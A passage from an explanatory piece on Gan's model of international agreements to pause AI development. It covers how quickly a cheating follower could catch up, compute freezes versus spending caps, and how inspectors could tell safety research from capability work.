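A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, that is too fast for an agreement to begin.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he instead used the catastrophe risks from his scenario, the agreement was workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, for instance because the cheating country could use it at once. If all that mattered was reaching the final level first, the follower would not benefit from cheating in this model, since the leader would still finish first after restarting. The conclusion that growing compute shortens the response time is more reliable than any of the dates.

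In Gan's model, the response time shrinks because the number of available operations keeps growing. A freeze on installed compute would stop that growth, while a cap on spending would only slow it. If each country could replace worn-out chips but never spend more on its whole stock, its compute would still double about every 22 months at the current rate of improvement in price-performance.

A freeze on computing power would also deny customers extra capacity. A pause on capability research alone would not, but inspectors would have to know what the chips are being used for. Cloud companies can tell training from inference, as Gan notes in the paper on allocating compute. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, so a country could report a run as safety work and use it to advance its capabilities.
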